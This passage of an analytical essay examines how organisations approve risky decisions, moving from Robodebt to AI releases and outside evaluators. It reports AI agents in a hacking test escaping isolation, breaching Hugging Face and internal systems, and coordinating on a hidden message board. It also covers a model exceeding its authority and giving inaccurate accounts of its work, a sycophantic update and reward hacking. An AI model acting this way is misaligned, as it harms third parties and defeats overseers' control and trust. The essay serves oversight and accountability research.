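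Robodebt was an automated Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The scheme would calculate her income as A$500 in every fortnight, and unless she could show otherwise, the government would demand money back for the 13 fortnights when she had earned nothing.

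Staff at the Department of Human Services, which delivered welfare payments, proposed the robodebt scheme in 2014. An assistant director was concerned that nobody had tested the idea with policy or legal experts, and a director shared her concern but felt he had no time (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). In November 2014, lawyers at a second department, Social Services, advised that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time, although Social Services warned in early 2015 that the law would have to change.

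A paper for the minister in February 2015 included that warning. But the proposal that went to the cabinet's budget committee in March didn't mention averaging, and an attached checklist said no new legislation was necessary. The committee approved the proposal on 25 March as one of 51 proposals in the same portfolio.

By January 2017, newspapers and welfare advocates were questioning whether the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reproduces an email that a deputy secretary at Human Services sent to the department's chief counsel that month. The deputy secretary wasn't sure they needed outside legal advice yet, and wanted to have something ready but "not scare the horses". The chief counsel replied that no existing advice covered the whole process, and two days later she recommended getting some. She sent that recommendation only to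 another deputy secretary, and nobody acted on it. The chief counsel later testified that neither of them would have been brave enough to confront the colleague who ran the scheme.

Social Services asked an outside law firm for legal advice on the robodebt scheme in 2018. InQueensland's *If legal advice isn’t what the government wants to hear* (2022) reported from the hearings that the firm's draft described potentially "catastrophic" consequences for the scheme, and that nobody took steps to finalise it. The government abandoned the method only after its most senior legal adviser found against it in September 2019. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

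Catherine Holmes, who led the Robodebt Royal Commission, wrote in her preface that it was remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality" (quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report*, 2024). In a sealed chapter, she found that the chief counsel had dishonestly held back from advising that averaging was unlawful, because of "an expectation that advice to that effect was unwanted by those executives".

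The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected that finding in 2026. It accepted that the chief counsel had seen a legal question but not "a real problem", and noted that she had recommended a full review. Of the six people Holmes referred, it cleared four and found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct. One had misled Social Services about averaging before the cabinet committee's decision, and the other had intentionally misled, or tried to mislead, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The two inquiries had largely the same documents but disagreed about what several people had believed.

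Holmes made a practical recommendation that doesn't depend on resolving that disagreement. Government lawyers should finalise draft advice within three months or record why they haven't, according to RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*. Officials could still avoid asking for advice, but they could no longer leave an unwelcome draft unfinished without explanation.

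### Conditions the three cases share

The table compares the evidence for six organisational conditions in each case.

| Condition | Challenger | 737 MAX | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date came before the review | Engineers objected the evening before a scheduled launch | Competition with Airbus drove the schedule | Staff had to meet the budget timetable |
| The reviewer answered to the product's owner | Thiokol depended on NASA's business | Boeing employed the authorised representatives | Government lawyers advised the executives who ran the scheme |
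| Objectors had to prove danger | Lund and Boisjoly both described this | Not clearly documented | Not clearly documented among officials |
| The scope was narrow | No launch rule covered the temperature of the joint | Boeing presented MCAS as part of an older system | Lawyers had advised on parts of the scheme but not the whole |
| Advice stayed informal | Not clearly documented, since Thiokol put its final recommendation in writing | Some representatives raised concerns only inside Boeing | Outside advice remained a draft |
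| The file left out dissent | Senior officials never heard that the engineers still objected | The FAA didn't receive some known concerns | The cabinet paper omitted the legal warning |

The last two conditions were especially harmful because they affected everyone further up the chain of approval. The senior NASA officials who approved Challenger's launch had honest reasons for confidence, since every document they saw supported it. They needed a form for naming the people who disagreed, and someone below them with a duty to fill it in.

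### When a review only gives comfort

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, doubted that more checking would solve such problems. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that audits can become rituals that comfort people without informing them. Auditors often can't judge something directly, such as whether a hospital treats patients well, so they check whether the hospital has a system for monitoring itself. Managers then work on producing records that auditors can check. After a scandal, people usually demand more auditing instead of asking whether the earlier audits were informative.

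In 2017 the acting Ombudsman reviewed Robodebt and accepted that the scheme was lawful, although his own staff had recommended otherwise. The Canberra Times reported that the Royal Commission criticised how he handled the question and wrote of a "shield against criticism" for "those wanting the scheme to continue unexamined". Officials could now cite an independent review, and the chief counsel testified that it had made her think the issue was resolved. In January she had still wanted legal advice, so the review seems to have left her worse informed than no review would have.

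But the pollution audits in Gujarat are a good counterexample to Power's criticism. They were close to an empty ritual, but became far more truthful once researchers changed the auditors' incentives. Power could answer that smoke is easy to measure again, and that he was mostly concerned with audits of things that are hard to remeasure. His criticism therefore applies more to Anthropic's yearly outside review, which covers the company's procedures, than to a hacking test that another team can repeat.

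### The approvals that no inquiry examined

Governments hold inquiries into disasters, so they rarely examine approvals made in the same way that turned out well. Six launches under the O-ring waivers came back safely, and no presidential commission investigated them at the time. The people on the call made a similar mistake when they argued over temperature. They concentrated on the flights with damage and missed a pattern that was obvious once someone included the flights without damage.

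Suppose 90% of large projects have a date fixed before the review. The chance that three disasters would all have one is then about 73%, even if fixed dates do no harm. If only 20% of projects have one, the chance is under 1%. These three cases cannot show how dangerous a condition is unless we also know how common it is among successful approvals. The reversed burden of proof at Thiokol is better evidence than the launch date, although it comes from a single evening, because Lund could compare that evening with many earlier reviews of the same boosters and said it was unusual.

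Hindsight can also make past mistakes look more obvious than they were. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical event had ended thought that outcome had been more predictable than people who didn't know. Boisjoly's warning looks decisive now, but on the night he had to admit that he couldn't quantify his concern, and another flight seemed to contradict him. The National Anti-Corruption Commission similarly warned that the arguments for Robodebt's legality look much weaker today than they did in January 2017, and pointed out that the Ombudsman had accepted them a few months later. But his acceptance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same investigation found that an official had set out to mislead him.

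## What the records of AI developers show

The inquiries into Challenger and Robodebt could demand emails and question the people who had signed off. Outsiders who study an AI release usually have only what the company chose to publish, what its staff told journalists, and what someone alleged in a lawsuit.

These records can still help distinguish four explanations for a bad approval: haste, honest error, moral disengagement and willful blindness. If the approvers were in a hurry, the records should show a launch date that left too little time for testing. If they made an honest mistake, the records should show that they looked at evidence that seemed good at the time. The other two explanations depend on what the approvers privately thought, which companies rarely publish.

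### A trial in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft has said that the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021, well before any law required them to, and used them on GPT-4. But Microsoft also tried GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance, according to a summary of a New Yorker investigation by the Indian outlet Madhyamam. Both accounts can be true, since a model can pass a review after people have started using it.

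Microsoft at first denied the story through its spokesman Frank Shaw, who told The New York Times that the Indian tests hadn't involved GPT-4. According to Madhyamam, the company confirmed GPT-4's involvement only after the New Yorker published its investigation. That confirmation makes it fairly certain that the tests used GPT-4.

The details are less certain, because they come from a short summary of someone else's reporting and are hard to reconcile. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the trial at the time, yet OpenAI had advised against it. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, hadn't mentioned it. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the trial by then, or who at Microsoft approved it.

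Press reports give some evidence of what Microsoft's approvers could have known. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers if it built an early model into Bing, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have run into the chatbot's problems months before it told the columnist Kevin Roose that it was in love with him. Microsoft told Semafor, without mentioning GPT-4, that it had been testing "a chat feature based on earlier models" in India since late 2020 and that what it learned had helped with the new Bing.

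Somebody at Microsoft may have honestly thought that a trial in one country didn't count as a release. Competition may also have made them impatient, though no deadline is publicly known. Skipping a safety review looks like avoiding information, but it was willful blindness only if the approver believed the board would very probably find something wrong. OpenAI's warning would be good evidence of that belief if it reached the approver before the trial began. The public accounts don't show when it did.

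### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported on how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o before launching it that May. Employees who spoke anonymously said that the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, and one employee said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited people to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

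A representative of the team that ran the tests agreed that the team had squeezed them into a single week, but said that this had been enough. He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with senior executives that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He also said that the team had top executives' full support. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but recognised that the launch had been stressful.

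The record supports haste better than the other explanations, since both sides agree that testing took a week and was stressful. The fallback plan is evidence against willful blindness, because a reviewer has less reason to avoid a bad result if it would only mean launching a different version, with the party going ahead as planned. Nobody has shown that a second week of tests would have found a danger that the first week missed.

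A similar complaint surfaced the following year, when Storyboard18 relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had recently given testers only a few days to check new models, much less time than in the past. The report was based on eight people familiar with the matter. OpenAI told the newspaper that automation had made its testing faster. The report also included a claim that testing had become less rigorous, from people whose names and jobs outsiders don't know. That claim matters more than the number of days, because a shorter test isn't necessarily a worse one.

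The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o. They allege that the product was sycophantic, made their son psychologically dependent on it and encouraged his suicide (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies liability.

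If the allegation about the flags is true, the company's software recorded them months after the launch, so they don't show what anyone knew when they approved the model. The disputed week of testing also dealt mainly with catastrophic risks, so extra time for the same tests might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would treat a distressed teenager over several months.

### The update that users liked

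OpenAI has published a much fuller account of a smaller decision, its release of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) came out a week later and explains how the company came to approve the update. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

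OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a score based on whether ChatGPT users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Staff tested this and several other changes separately, and each looked like an improvement. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model then went through four kinds of review. Automated tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI was also working on tests for problems such as deception, but used them mainly to track progress rather than to block a release. The small number of ordinary users who tried the new version alongside the old one seemed to like it.

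In the fourth review, experienced staff talked to the model at length before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't call it sycophancy, although colleagues had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but that work hadn't become part of the approval process.

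The approvers had good test results and a vague complaint. They launched the update because users had responded well to it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

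Willison (2025), a software developer who comments on AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the vibe checks. The user trial was a particularly poor test for sycophancy because people often enjoy flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of such updates are sycophantic, and that users like 90% of the sycophantic ones and 70% of the others. A favourable trial would raise the chance that an update is sycophantic from 20% to 24%. If expert testers find 60% of sycophantic updates slightly off and only 15% of the others, their complaint would raise it further, to 56%. The approvers gave more weight to the user trial, although on these assumptions the testers' vague complaint was much better evidence.

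Honest error explains most of this. The approvers misread the evidence they had, and OpenAI's account contains no sign of a deadline. They also resemble Clara, the invented reviewer who saw a number below the limit and never thought about who might be hurt. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't been focusing on how many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and the testers' worry seems to have reached the approvers as a concern about style.

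OpenAI published no internal messages that could reveal willful blindness or moral disengagement, and it refers to the people who approved the release only as "we". It had little reason to invent the embarrassing parts of its account, such as the testers' complaint, but it decided what to leave out.

OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was someone's judgement and the user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

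### Rules that several departments approved

Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in August 2025 on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which workers used to decide what the company's chatbots could acceptably say. The standards allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, including the company's chief ethicist.

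Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and contrary to its policies, and that the company should never have allowed such conversations. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently.

This source is strong in one respect, since Meta didn't dispute the text or who had approved it. Unlike in the other cases, the approvers could have discovered the problem just by reading the page, without a test. The passage also limited what a chatbot could tell a young child, so whoever wrote it had evidently thought about what to allow, which makes a drafting error less likely.

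But the people who approved the document may not have read all of it. A lawyer might have checked the sections on defamation and assumed that the policy staff had checked the sections on children, while the policy staff assumed that the lawyer had. That would be diffusion of responsibility in the everyday sense, though not necessarily moral disengagement, because neither would have known that anything was wrong. An approver who read the passage, disliked it and signed because the ethicist had already signed would be a much clearer case of moral disengagement. Meta could probably tell which happened from the document's editing history and comments, which it hasn't published.

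### Asking the staff

Anthropic used its own employees' opinions to decide whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its safety framework at the time set the threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

Automated tests had once been enough to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold. But Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic had considered this easy to rule out, according to the system card, the safety document it published with the model in November 2025. The company therefore relied partly on a survey of 18 staff, most of them among the heaviest internal users of its coding tool. Half thought the model had at least doubled their productivity. Two called it a near-complete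 replacement for an entry-level researcher, with important caveats, but none thought it had crossed the threshold.

The result was less clear for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better supporting software. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely", explaining that several of them had given other answers that fitted badly with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. All five either had meant a different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic concluded that nobody thought the model qualified.

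The follow-up may have corrected real misunderstandings. But Anthropic directed it at the people whose answers would have caused trouble, and some of the other 11 may have misunderstood the question too. Suppose that four of the 16 really think the model qualifies and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey would show six yeses, three of them mistaken. If the company questions only those six, it will correct the three mistakes and end with three yeses, but it will miss the fourth person who thinks the model qualifies and answered no by mistake. A more serious worry is that an employee may change her mind when a colleague asks whether she really meant an answer that could complicate a launch.

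The next change made the surveys a little more open. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic reported that one of 18 respondents thought the model already qualified, and four others gave it an even chance of qualifying after three months of work on its supporting software. The company suspected that talking with the respondents would lower these numbers, as it had before, but this time it didn't talk with them.

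Ben, the invented reviewer who searched for flaws in unwelcome results until he believed the model was safe, and a careful researcher who had noticed five inconsistent questionnaires would both have carried out the Opus 4.6 follow-up much as Anthropic did. Willful blindness is a poor explanation, because Anthropic asked the question, published the awkward first answers and warned that such judgements would become more ambiguous. Haste may have played a part, but a survey of 16 people doesn't take long to repeat properly. Anthropic could have asked someone with no stake in the launch to re-interview a random selection from both groups without being told how each person had answered.

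### The tests that continued

Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had approved internal tests of models, one of which was never going to be released to the public. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, staff had authorised running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. They had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. The test environment was supposed to isolate the models from the internet, and nobody had authorised an attack on another company.

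Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible until about a week later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that by then the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 secrets stored there.

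OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
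| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, then rebuilt it with new restrictions |
| 7 July | OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about | Tests of hacking ability resumed |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests and, the next day, linked them to Hugging Face |

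The staff on call on 27 June investigated the alert and found its source, so they weren't willfully blind in any obvious way. They may have thought the agents were still safely contained. An agent misbehaving in a hacking test may also have seemed fairly normal. OpenAI says that models finding unintended ways to score well is a long-standing problem, that it works on this constantly, and that it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. If staff had come to expect such behaviour, this would be what Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. OpenAI hasn't published the messages that could show whether they reasoned this way.

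The restart on 7 July is harder to explain. By then responders had seen that the intruder could take over an important internal service. They had closed the routes they knew about, and may have sincerely believed that this was enough. Agents reached the internet again within about a day. OpenAI doesn't say why it resumed so soon or who approved the restart, so it is reasonable to suspect haste, but there is no direct evidence of it.

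The people who decided in July also didn't know something their colleagues had seen in May, like the executive in the invented company whose staff each knew part of the truth. If the May team didn't know whom to tell, that was an organisational failure. It would be worse if a manager had deliberately kept the information from the incident team.

Another warning came from ExploitGym's creators, who had suggested that some of the test's tasks might be impossible. 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model OpenAI tested. These make up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get, and agents that worked for longer were more likely to join in. It is unclear whether anyone considered this combination before authorising the runs.

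OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It said the models' actions were unintended and the safeguards on its public products would have flagged many of them. OpenAI also acknowledged in its public statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the models had been running under reduced safeguards. California's attorney general, who has sued the company, alleges a more culpable state of mind. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research covered only 7 to 13 July, so it can't establish what staff were thinking in May and June.

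OpenAI shifted the burden of proof to those who want an activity to continue after a serious alert. Its new monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have needed a reason to let it continue. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers also wanted the burden of proof to fall on those in favour of going ahead.

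OpenAI also said it would specify who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. It said it paused certain training for two weeks and restarted its largest run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said its later safety measures include an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may be right, but the company made the estimate when it already knew what to look for. A fairer test came on 20 September, when an agent in training got round a restriction and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.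 The software met its target, but the people, or the tools they had for stopping a run, were slower than the new rule seems to intend.

Within weeks of the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reported. Google has also disclosed a test incident. These incidents make it less likely that one careless team at OpenAI fully explains what happened. They don't excuse the decision to restart the tests, because by then OpenAI had warnings of its own.

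### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Astra sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

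Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had improved in other ways, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Jain described the choice as a trade-off.

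OpenAI had a launch date, a more persistent model and a developer conference the following day, but still did not approve the release. This is evidence that its approvers do not always make excuses or avoid bad news. They had run tests that could give an unwelcome result, and they acted on what they found. The decision also looks consistent with the company's 2025 promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

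It was an easier test of that promise than the sycophancy case, though. In April 2025 the numbers were good and the approvers had only some colleagues' impressions as evidence of a problem, while in September 2026 formal evaluations had found one. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. It had just paused some work on its most capable models, and state attorneys general were asking about the Hugging Face attack. Releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have been very hard to defend that month. A refusal made without outside scrutiny would be better evidence of how the company normally decides.

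The public account also comes almost entirely from OpenAI, through interviews and a statement. The Journal didn't report which two evaluations the model had done worse on, and it is unclear who made the final decision or whether anyone argued for release.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had recently resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access. In those seven weeks, it may have fixed the faults or decided they were tolerable. If OpenAI published the new model's results on the same two evaluations, and the pass marks it had set before running them, outsiders could tell which it did.

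## The terms on which outside evaluators work inside AI companies

An evaluator working inside OpenAI could have compared GPT-6.2 Astra with the version the company had shelved, without waiting for OpenAI to publish the results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outsiders this kind of access on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said his company would do the same. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the dangers of AI, had already spent part of that summer inside OpenAI on much tighter terms.

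### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it let two METR staff and one Redwood researcher investigate. Mother Jones reported that they first had two days on site, and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

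The investigators had far more material than they could read. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' work often missed key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand. He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what a group of AI agents is doing and aiming at.

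This weakness makes the investigators' statements that something didn't happen less reliable than their positive findings. If an AI assistant flags a message in which one of OpenAI's agents plans a break-in, a person can read the message and see whether the assistant was right. It is much harder to check that the assistant didn't overlook similar messages. A person could read a random sample of 300 messages it had passed over, but even if all of them were harmless, that would only show, with about 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the rest were important. If the assistant had passed over 50,000 messages, almost 500 important ones could still be among them.

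The investigators also couldn't query the internal research model that was most involved in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the model had written, but they couldn't rerun it under different conditions to test explanations for its behavior. Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study", which is fair, though most of the evidence for that criticism came from the investigators.

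METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to attack the software that monitors the company's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

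OpenAI received a 61-page report on the monitoring software, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. METR had obtained better terms a few months earlier, when it assessed internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers of the summer's public summary had no such assurance. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

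### Accenture and the open letter

On 18 September Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models, attacking their safeguards, and assessing whether they behave as their developers intend. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access "comparable to an employee's". They are to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff, and they will also be able to report incidents.

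This description is generous, and the arrangement is unfinished. Anthropic said that many details were still being worked out, and that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. It also said that it remained responsible for the safety of its models. That statement matters because an executive with a famous consulting firm working inside the company may find it easier to feel that somebody else is handling the danger.

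Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It said it does so because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture will need customers for the capacity it builds, and only a few companies develop frontier models.

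ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that Accenture would do similar work for other developers and that Anthropic would bring in other evaluators. More customers would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but they would also notice how Accenture treats Anthropic, and some may prefer a lenient evaluator, as the factory owners in Gujarat did.

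Accenture and Anthropic also have other business together, including a joint group that helps large organisations adopt Anthropic's model, Claude. This work could matter more to Accenture than the evaluation fee. If Accenture earned $50 million a year from evaluating Claude and $500 million from helping clients use it (both figures are invented), a report that scared off clients who bring in a tenth of that $500 million would cost it as much as losing the whole evaluation contract.

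More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter about such ties on the day Anthropic announced the deal. They asked for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" and set three minimum conditions. A frontier AI company should not own or govern the evaluator, the two should have no other significant business relationship, and no payment or reward should depend on the evaluator's findings.

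Accenture appears to meet the first condition, since no public term makes its pay depend on its findings. It appears to fail the second, unless its other work with Anthropic is too small to count as significant. The letter doesn't forbid a developer to pay a flat fee, but field evidence on auditors suggests that client payment can itself be a problem when the client also chooses the auditor. A developer could also reward a favourable report by renewing the contract, even if no one writes this down.

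The case for Accenture is that it knows how businesses use AI, which a small research group may not, and that it could survive losing Anthropic as a client. But the person in charge of the account may have much more to lose than the firm does, as with Arthur Andersen and Enron.

Anthropic has also been talking to METR about taking part, with METR paying its own way. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Taking no money from AI companies doesn't fully address this concern, since people can also be reluctant to embarrass their friends.

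METR's published work on Anthropic is some evidence against favouritism. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, publishing one review on 20 October and the other on 5 November. The November review examined the risks of using AI to speed up AI research, and its findings worried people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). However, Amodei was arguing at the time that the industry should slow down, so an alarming report about the speed of AI research didn't necessarily hurt Anthropic. A finding that Anthropic had broken one of its own promises would test METR's independence more.

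### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce, a research nonprofit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will monitor training runs and help fix problems.

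The developer chose the evaluator in all five of the arrangements below.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Other ties to the developer | What it may see | Whom it may speak to | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Joint business group | As much as an employee, in principle | Employees | Rules not settled when announced |
| Apollo, at OpenAI | Unclear | Earlier joint research | Agreed models, code, data and training records | Staff OpenAI has approved | Two reports, with possible redactions |
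| METR, at OpenAI | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Earlier evaluations | Selected versions of a model, test records and monitoring records from one training run | Unclear | Unclear |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Models and safety documents OpenAI has approved | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Unclear |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it | Training runs and the inner workings of models | Unclear | Will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

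Apollo's terms are the clearest. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 days of work if all six are full-time. They can query versions of a model saved at different stages of training, read its recorded reasoning and see what the training rewarded. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

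Apollo will publish one report on what training encouraged models to do, and another on testing, internal use and whether bad behaviour would be detectable. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rules for these reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can check them, which the researchers who tested OpenAI's monitors that summer were not free to do.

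Under another rule, Apollo can't publish a claim on an employee's word alone. If an engineer says that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo can look for independent proof, such as a gap in the monitor's logs, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming the fact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule is useful because employees can be mistaken, and a rumour in an official report could do a lot of damage. A formal statement is also harder for the company to retract than a casual remark. But OpenAI can keep a true and embarrassing story out of the report if Apollo can't find independent proof. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not necessarily what it was.

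OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee outside this group approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they talk substantively. AI companies have a legitimate reason for caution, because an evaluator may later work with a rival. Reuters has reported that the companies worry secrets could leak this way.

But a short list can miss the right people even if the company draws it up honestly. If 5 of 200 researchers know about a fault and OpenAI picks 20 contacts at random, there is about a 59% chance that none of them knows about it. OpenAI would presumably pick people who work on the subject, which should improve the odds, but more for faults it already knows to look for than for ones nobody in charge has heard about.

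### Does OpenAI have a veto?

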